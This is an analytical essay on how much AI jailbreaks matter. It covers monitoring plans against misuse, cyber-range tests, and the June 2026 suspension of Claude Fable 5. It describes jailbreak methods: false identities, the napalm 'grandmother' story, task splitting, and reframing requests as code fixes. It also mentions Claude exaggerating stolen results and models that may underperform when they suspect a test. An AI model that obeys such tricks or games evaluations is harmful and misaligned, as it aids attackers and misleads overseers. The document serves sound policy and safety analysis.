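Alexander noted that Redwood had to find and correct six thousand bad responses to halve their frequency. If each further halving took another six thousand, reducing the frequency about a thousandfold would take ten halvings and 60,000 examples, and some failures would remain. He predicted that OpenAI would keep doing this until it had probably solved its public relations problem and ChatGPT was about as secure as ordinary computer systems, which intelligence agencies and a few obsessives can still break. That might be good enough for several more products, but not for a system in which a single failure would be disastrous, or for one that behaved well only when watched.

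The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes a broader form of this argument. Its *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* quotes a 2023 statement by OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever that they had no solution for steering a potentially superintelligent AI.

The LessWrong forum post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* goes further than Alexander did. Inner misalignment means that a model trained to behave as intended has learned a different objective, which shows only when conditions change. Some optimists expect capable models to pick up human values from their training text more or less automatically. The post argues that "don't help people cause serious harm" should then be one of the easiest rules to learn, because it is simple and appears throughout the training text, and because companies have strong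 commercial reasons to reinforce it. Yet models that refuse a request in English have complied when users put it in Zulu, in the past tense or inside a computer file. The post concludes that the models learned narrow cues that usually accompany harmful requests rather than the rule itself.

One commenter objected that being fooled is different from having bad goals, citing the boy in the novel *Ender's Game* who destroys an alien planet because adults have told him it is a simulation. Another replied that a jailbroken model often seems to know that what it is doing is wrong, more like a person talked into murder. The commenters then argued about how jailbreaks work. Some depend on deception. In a well-known one, the user claimed to miss a late grandmother who used to recite the recipe for napalm at bedtime. A model that believes this story is gullible, but it may be trying to be kind. The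 comparison with the boy doesn't fit jailbreaks that switch off refusals with a string of gibberish, because the gibberish doesn't make the model believe anything false.

A different reply is that a language model can play many characters, so a jailbreak may leave the polite assistant's values intact and bring out another character who doesn't share them. The post's author accepted that this was a better description, but thought that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. That seems right for a company selling access to the system.

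The same commenter also claimed that mathematicians had proved jailbreaks unfixable, because a suitable prompt could make any possible behaviour almost certain, but withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Another participant pointed out that even a real proof that such prompts exist wouldn't show that jailbreaks are unfixable. The right password opens any encrypted file, but encryption is still useful because finding the password takes too much computation.

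Jailbreaks are good evidence that refusal training often teaches a narrower rule than its designers intended, but much weaker evidence that a model has harmful aims when nobody is attacking it. FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It suggests that a well-intentioned model which attackers can exploit would not necessarily be dangerous, and that the greater concern is weaknesses in the "helper" systems that shape or supervise another model. If a model can exploit its supervisor's mistakes during training, it may learn to do that instead of what its developer wanted.

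The practical implications also differ from those of the misuse argument. A good classifier can stop a dangerous answer from reaching a misuser without changing what the model has learned, so it would greatly reduce misuse without addressing Alexander's complaint.

### Whether today's work will be obsolete

If future models are very different from today's, early work may be wasted. In *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, Greenblatt (2025) considers this objection to present safety research in general "mostly right", but gives two reasons why models of roughly today's ability may still matter later.

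One reason is that developers may not be confident that their most capable models aren't secretly working against them, so they may have to monitor those models with weaker ones they trust. If the best trusted models are about as capable as current ones, practice with current models is directly useful. He expects the best trusted models to be a good deal more capable than that, but isn't sure.

The other is that computing power may be scarcer than labour once AI systems do much of the research. He imagines an experiment that takes a million runs of a model, plus AI labour to set it up that uses as much computing power as another thousand runs. Even if redesigning the experiment for a model that needs a hundredth of the computing power took ten times as much labour, the total would fall from 1,001,000 runs' worth to about 20,000 (10,000 for labour and 10,000 for the experiment). With savings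 that large, much future research might take place on models no more capable than today's.

Both reasons concern AI safety research as a whole, so they only indirectly support fixing a particular jailbreak now. A commenter offered a comparison with American nuclear weapons, which did not all have permissive action links (locks against unauthorised use) until the late 1980s. The commenter blamed the delay on having to add the locks to weapons designed without them. This is a reasonable argument for building in safeguards such as identity checks and record-keeping early, since they will probably still work when the model changes. It is a weaker argument for patches that teach one model to refuse one kind of trick.

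### Whether better safeguards lead to riskier releases

Early work could also backfire. Under a policy with capability thresholds, a developer may release a dangerous model once its safeguards are strong enough, so better safeguards can lead to the release of a model that would otherwise have stayed private. Greenblatt noted that serious misuse would threaten AI companies' commercial success. Preventing it therefore helps those companies grow, which is good or bad depending on what one thinks of them.

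Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on what the developer would have done otherwise. Suppose a model would cause $500 million of expected harm a year with weak safeguards and $50 million with strong ones. If the developer would have kept a weakly protected model private, strong safeguards lead it to release the model and raise the expected harm from zero to $50 million. If it would have released the model anyway, they reduce the expected harm by $450 million. The two effects balance when the chance of a release with weak safeguards is 10%, because 10% of $500 million is $50 million. Above that, strong safeguards reduce expected harm, even without counting the good the model does.

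With several companies competing to release similar models, 10% seems a low threshold. However, the calculation assumes that the developer knows how good its safeguards are. If it believes they stop 95% of the harm when they stop only 50%, it will release the model and cause the full $500 million in harm. Attackers have broken many defences that looked strong at first, so this is a real danger, and honest testing is at least as important as the safeguards themselves.

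### Managing misuse without robust models

Greenblatt and Shlegeris argue that a developer can prevent catastrophic misuse even if all its models remain about as easy to jailbreak as GPT-4 or Claude 2 was. They assume that a would-be bioterrorist needs the equivalent of many hours of expert advice and so must ask at least hundreds of questions, each of which gives the developer a chance to notice.

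Their plan starts with removing virology and related biology from the training data of the main model. Scientists who need that knowledge would submit something like a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price to use a separate model. Several different AI monitors would check the conversations. Some might be given only the question or only the answer, so that a trick that gets past one is less likely to get past them all. Experts would read the most suspicious exchanges, report suspected terrorists to the police, and ban anyone trying to jailbreak the model so that they can't keep trying new prompts until one works.

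The monitors don't need to be very good. Suppose that experts can read only the most suspicious 0.1% of exchanges, that a dangerous question has just a 5% chance of being among them, and that an attacker needs 100 questions. The chance of catching the attacker before the end is

*1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%.*

The chance of catching an attacker depends heavily on the number of questions, falling to about 79% with 30 questions and about 40% with 10. The calculation also assumes that each question is an independent chance of detection. If one attacker in five had a disguise that always worked, the overall chance of catching an attacker could not exceed 80%, however many questions the plot required.

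Even at 99.4%, about one of 200 attackers would get through on average. The two authors would shut down the biology model or tighten the checks once more than three investigations into suspected bioweapon plots were open.

Hacking is different because many people already do it for a living, and a model mainly makes their work cheaper. The post's rough guess is that preventing $100 million of damage might require keeping hacking requests below 100,000, or $1,000 of damage per request. A developer could therefore miss many requests without allowing damage on that scale. But it can't easily remove hacking skills from a general-purpose model or check every customer's identity. The estimate also looks dated, because a single request can now set an AI agent working for hours.

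O'Gara liked the plan but pointed out that it still depends on automated monitors, which attackers can also try to jailbreak. Using people instead would be expensive. He estimated that a ChatGPT subscriber paying $20 a month might send 300 messages. Checking them at 15 seconds each would take 75 minutes, which would cost $6.25 at $5 an hour or $18.75 at $15 an hour. More robust monitors would leave fewer messages for people to read. He agreed that Claude 2 could probably have met the 5% standard, but warned that new attacks or models that also accept images might make monitoring harder. Developers following the plan would therefore still need some robustness, though less than they would without it.

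Other readers raised problems that better monitors wouldn't fix. One expected that a model with superhuman ability in some area might give dangerous help in a handful of answers, and that governments would then try hard to attack it. Greenblatt agreed that this was a scary possibility for specialised biological tools, and suggested that a person could check every request to them. Another reader argued that a biology student banned by mistake would move to a competitor with fewer checks, so the strictest company would lose customers. The plan also does nothing about open-weight models, as its authors admit. They would keep the most dangerous models from being released with open weights, at least until other defences are strong enough.

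Greenblatt and O'Gara disagreed less about the value of robustness than their exchange might suggest. Greenblatt thought that more robust models would help considerably, but that most safety researchers would do more good by working on the risk of AI systems themselves seizing power. He also expected people to notice large-scale hacking or manipulation, and governments to restrict access to the models, before the damage became extreme. O'Gara thought robustness should make up at most 5% or 10% of safety researchers' work at the time, but he expected the field to grow to perhaps 10,000 people within the decade and wanted some of them working on robustness.

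## Whether dangerous capabilities have arrived

O'Gara and Greenblatt were arguing about models that nobody had built yet. By September 2026, OpenAI was selling a model that, by the company's own assessment, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In biology, developers have mostly said that they cannot rule out serious danger, which is a much weaker claim.

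### How a threshold governs a release

A capability threshold requires developers to have stronger safeguards in place before they release a model, and it may apply even when nobody is sure that the model has the dangerous ability. Anthropic, for example, must use the stronger safeguards unless it has determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold.

A model crosses Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts only the harm that AI adds to what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023. This baseline is fixed, so Claude stays above the threshold even if a free model matches Claude's capabilities.

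OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a High level and a Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal. A Critical model needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

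Testers usually measure dangerous capabilities with the safeguards switched off, because otherwise a model that refuses to write an attack would look unable to write one. The tests therefore estimate what an attacker would gain from a complete bypass, not how likely a bypass is.

The non-profit SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model before its release in November 2026. One version had no biological safeguards, another had refusal training but no biological classifiers, and others had all the safeguards planned for the public release. An early version without classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied another version, which refused all such requests. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so testing only the public product would have missed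 the weakness.

A public model can become less helpful for hacking while the underlying model gets better at it. OpenAI tested its models on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened the default limits in response and acknowledged that the new model was less useful than the old one even for permitted security work.

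### What the developers have declared

| Date | Model | Developer's decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 protections against CBRN misuse | Precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Access for a small number of organisations | Skill at finding software flaws |
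| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Below the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic's assessment |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | Test results |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry | OpenAI's assessment |

The first three decisions are weak evidence that dangerous abilities had arrived. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections it applied. It wanted to develop and refine them before they were needed, as the preparation argument recommends, and said it might remove them if the model was below the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under the older, weaker standard. OpenAI likewise said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse and carry out tasks, would meaningfully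 help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6 Astra began as a precaution too. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said only that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, the company had more evidence from tests in which experts had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

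On 3 September OpenAI released the model broadly with stronger protections, but initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers (*Safety overview*, 2026). So two of O'Gara's premises now hold for hacking: a model can give substantial help, and the public can use that model with only safeguards limiting the help it gives.

### Hacking in simulated networks

There is also independent evidence beyond OpenAI's self-assessment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges for models to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours.

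In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier version had never done.

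Nobody was defending these networks, and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but said it couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has three separate groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, management and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on each machine. Unlike The Last Ones, which contains flaws planted for the attacker to find, Zero Energy has no planted route in. A model has to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which gives it control of the research part of the network. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according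 to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved this simulated network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were independent, its results would imply a true success rate on this network of at least about 78%, with 95% confidence (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

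Several features of the test made the attack easier. A configuration error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, though they still had no passwords. No security team was watching for them. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly with the simulation. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and a bigger budget or a human partner might have helped the models get further.

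Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also said that the simulated network the models broke into may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

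Tests by the security firm Irregular suggest that detection is still a serious obstacle. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 100% of tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored 52% on evasion, barely above the older model's 51%. Irregular judged that the new model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. GPT-6.2 Astra also failed at the firm's 15 hardest challenges. These results do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's Critical rating, which requires success against many hardened systems rather than all of them.

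The pace of change makes it risky to rely on such gaps. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks, in human working time, that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI could no longer measure Mythos Preview's limit, because the test set had only six tasks of eight hours or more and the model completed all six every time.

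### How long a restricted release holds

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly to give defenders a head start, but a single company can't stop competitors from building similar models. By early May, AISI's results for GPT-5.5 were close to those for Mythos Preview, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected.

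Anthropic now sells one underlying model in two versions. The public gets Fable, whose classifiers block tasks such as writing exploits and most biology research. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

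This arrangement hinders honest specialists less, but it makes robustness to jailbreaks matter more. When only a few vetted organisations had Mythos Preview, an outsider needed a stolen account or the model's parameters to use it. Now anyone with an ordinary account can try to jailbreak Fable. In June 2026, the US government took one such jailbreak seriously enough to act against Fable 5.

### A campaign in which attackers talked Claude round

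In the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, hackers used a much less capable model through Claude Code, the company's programming tool. They told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections would have been little help because they covered only CBRN weapons.

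According to Anthropic, Claude scanned the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and collected passwords. It then sorted stolen data by likely value. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. The group succeeded against only a small number of targets. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work or presenting public information as secret.

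Security specialists doubted parts of this account. Dan Tentler, founder of Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Others complained that Anthropic had not published indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let outsiders look for the same attackers and check the story. The group relied mainly on common, freely available hacking tools, and most of the attacks failed. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its model was powerful and that its monitoring worked.

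Even if the 80–90% figure is right, it does not measure uplift. Narayanan and his co-authors would point out that state hackers could have attacked the same organisations without Claude. Claude may have let them run more operations. If it saved 80% of the human working time, the same staff could run five times as many, and at 90% ten times as many, provided that staff time had been the limit. But Anthropic did not show that its percentage measured time saved, and checking Claude's false claims must have taken up some of any time saved.

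The campaign therefore supports the preparation side mainly on one narrow point, that real attackers got past a leading model's safeguards with a simple false claim about who they were. LayerX found almost the same loophole in Claude five months later.

More recent attacks are less informative about jailbreaks. The Jakarta Post mentions AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but does not say which models the attackers used. They might have bypassed a safeguard, used an open-weight model, or asked only for help that any model would give.

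### Biology

The best direct evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026. It resembles the experiment Greenblatt asked for two years earlier. The researchers assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could use the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main measure, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

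Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so two more successes would have put the language-model group ahead. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6. The trial is good evidence that the models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it can't rule out that they nearly doubled a small chance of success. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though this may have been luck.

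Even a tiny effect could matter for a rare catastrophe. Suppose that 100 people a year tried to cause a pandemic and a model raised each person's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points. That would add about 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a pandemic, though the effect on each person would be hundreds of times smaller than the trial could detect.

The participants also used models from mid-2025, and no similar trial has tested the much stronger models of 2026. A newer model might catch a novice's mistake that an older one missed, or give clearer instructions during lab work. But better advice doesn't supply practical skill or materials, so a large improvement on knowledge tests might translate into only a small one in the laboratory. SecureBio found no distinct step change in biology between GPT-6.2 Astra and earlier models, although it rated all of them as highly capable.

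The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who start with the skills that novices lack. Anthropic considered this group in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its published safety assessment of the two models. The company concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company has since revised that threshold, so a later finding that a model has not crossed it may not mean quite the same thing.

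In November Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. It had given teams 16 hours to complete difficult scientific projects with the model's help, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders thought reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have counted as crossing it.

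A model might also perform below its ability in such tests. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worries that a model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform. He noted that the new OpenAI models did slightly worse than their predecessor on some biology tests, though he still doubted that they had reached the Critical level.

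In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). This suggests that at least some people with relevant skills are seeking such help from AI, and that the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm is therefore not zero. It does not show that the scientists intended to build a weapon, or that Claude told them anything they could not have found elsewhere.

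### Where the low-harm reading still fits

The view that jailbreaks do little harm still fits scams and ordinary disinformation fairly well. Developers have not closed the loopholes. The Spokesman-Review reports that researchers at the University of Technology Sydney got a commercial model to create a disinformation campaign about an Australian political party, with images and posts for different platforms, just by calling the task a simulation. But a propagandist can get much the same material from an open-weight model. This argument is weaker for persuasion in live conversation, where a newer model could have a larger advantage over open-weight ones.

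It also fits much routine hacking, such as flooding websites with traffic or scanning for flaws that every security tool already detects, but it no longer fits the most advanced hacking. A jailbreak that gave full access to GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities would give an unskilled attacker abilities that, on AISI's evidence, even a leading model from earlier the same year could not provide. The jailbreak would become less valuable as competitors and open-weight models caught up, and it would provide less if it weakened the model's answers. Nobody has yet shown that full access would be enough against an organisation with good detection.

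The evidence on biology doesn't clearly support either view. The trial gives some support to the view that jailbreaks do little harm, for novices using mid-2025 models. For later models and for experts, there is too little evidence to show that a jailbreak would make little difference, and the possible harm is so large that a developer can't safely take the lack of evidence to mean the risk is low.

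## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government acted against Claude Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic's customers lost access to the model for almost three weeks. Nobody has shown publicly that the jailbreak helped an attacker do anything new. But officials acted because they thought the model was dangerous without its safeguards, so both sides of the dispute can cite the case.

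### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the version with looser safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic described Fable's abilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview, which the company had kept from the public in April. Releasing such a model to everyone made sense only if the new safeguards worked.

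Anthropic doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US government, AISI, outside firms and Anthropic's staff then spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and warned at launch that people would find some.

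SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the model's launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real one. The government acted on a different finding, from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report on how its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.

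At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, placing both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality, so it cut off all users. Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models, and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality. Export controls were an odd way to deal with a jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while a British hospital's security team would have lost access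 to the model.

On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What the jailbreak produced

The most detailed public description of Amazon's work comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review the report. In her account, quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, for security issues. Fable refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

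Asking a model to repair code can reveal as much as asking it to find the code's flaws. For example, a program might reserve space for a 100-character name but never check the length of what a user types. A model that repairs it will add a check, and anyone who compares the two versions can see where the flaw was. To test the repair, someone sends a 200-character name and confirms that the program rejects it. The same test on an unrepaired copy overflows the reserved space and may crash the program. Attacks often begin with a crash like this, although turning it into control of the computer usually takes much more work.

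Anthropic said on 30 June that Fable had identified several flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company then gave the same material to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had given access only to routine defensive work.

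If those tests are accurate, the outputs in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no uplift. But the tests don't show what else the jailbreak could have produced. Some of the flaws were already public, so they may have been in the models' training data, and Anthropic called the ones it saw relatively simple. A weaker model that matches Fable on easy flaws may do much worse on hard ones. The jailbreak would be more useful to an attacker if "fix this code", which would look just as innocent, also worked on a large, well-checked program whose remaining flaws only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its account doesn't describe any test on harder code.

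Anthropic's description also changed. On 12 June the company mentioned only a small number of minor, previously known flaws, and it did not mention the exploit code until its 30 June account. It wrote the earlier statement within hours of the directive and may not have had all the facts.

### The safety margin

The severity of such a jailbreak depends partly on what Fable's classifiers were supposed to block. In July, Anthropic published a list that divides cybersecurity requests into four groups.

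| Group | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotaging a power or water system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

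The classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and this safety margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks everything above 70. A disguise that lowers the score of a request for an exploit by 25 points, from 90 to 65, gets it through. If the developer lowers the limit to 40, the same disguise no longer works on that request. It works only on requests that would otherwise score between 40 and 65, most of which are harmless. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

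The company distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak by how far they get:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable reported by 30 June as minor. FAR.AI's tests in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* did not break Fable's safeguards.

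Most of what Amazon obtained fits the label "minor", because finding flaws that other models can find belongs to the low-risk group. The exploit code fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Even one piece of exploit code sounds more like the product of a narrow harmful jailbreak. Haiku 4.5 could write the same code, which is a good reason to think the code did no damage, but Fable's safeguards still let through a kind of output they were meant to stop. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they target high-risk domains.

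A wide margin also creates more jailbreaks. If Anthropic had allowed Fable to review code for simple flaws, Amazon's researchers could have found those flaws just by asking it, and they would have had much less to report. An attacker would have been no worse off. Counting jailbreaks therefore makes a cautious developer look worse than a permissive one.

### The new classifier and its cost

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained another classifier to recognise Amazon's technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest Fable may give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would handle a new technique.

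Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic itself says only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had led the commerce secretary to act.

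The new classifier blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic has not said how much more often. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had already found the model too restrictive at its first release. The Resilient Cyber article reports that its author triggered the classifiers while using Fable to look for research on jailbreaks.

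Even a small increase in wrongly blocked requests can affect many people. Suppose Fable receives a million coding requests a day, ten of them use Amazon's technique, and the new classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of the rest. It would then interrupt about 1,000 legitimate requests a day to stop ten attempts.

A block usually interrupts the user only mildly, because Fable tells them about it and passes the request to Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find all the flaws in Amazon's report, so someone who types "fix this code" may still learn about the same flaws. The new classifier therefore prevents harm only if Fable would have found something that Opus 4.8 would miss. Anthropic says the technique never led Fable to find anything like that.

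### The government's case

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's position. He wrote on X on 13 June that the government had told Anthropic about the jailbreak and asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Dario Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government had imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic fixed the problem.

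Sacks also rejected Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was not serious. He wrote that neither the government nor the "trusted partner" that reported it agreed with Anthropic, as quoted by New Kerala (2026). He said Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, and he found it hard to see how a jailbreak that made such a weapon usable could not be serious.

Anthropic told officials that other models could produce the same results. Fortune (2026) reports that this did not persuade them because they believed the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic and said none of this would have happened if the company had paused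 access or moved to fix the problem.

The two accounts of Friday's talks are hard to reconcile. Sacks described a simple request that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that Lutnick had not specified the concern in his letter. Both accounts could be partly true. Anthropic had by then seen a demonstration and judged it minor, and officials may have been unable or unwilling to explain why they disagreed. The government might also have had evidence that it never made public.

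### How far the public evidence goes

Anthropic published its account without Amazon's report or the directive. Even Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive*, an entry in a public tracker of policy changes, lists Anthropic's statement as its source. The tests on weaker models, the 99% figure and CAISI's opinion all rest on Anthropic's word, and the company had a lot of money at stake.

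Moussouris, who used to work at Microsoft and has advised the government on cybersecurity, provides the best outside check on Anthropic's account. According to Techzine, she says she is the only external expert to have read the report. Anthropic gave it to her, but she told The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, that the company is not paying her. Her description of the experiment supports Anthropic's claim that the work looked like ordinary defence, but it can't confirm what the weaker models did in Anthropic's own tests.

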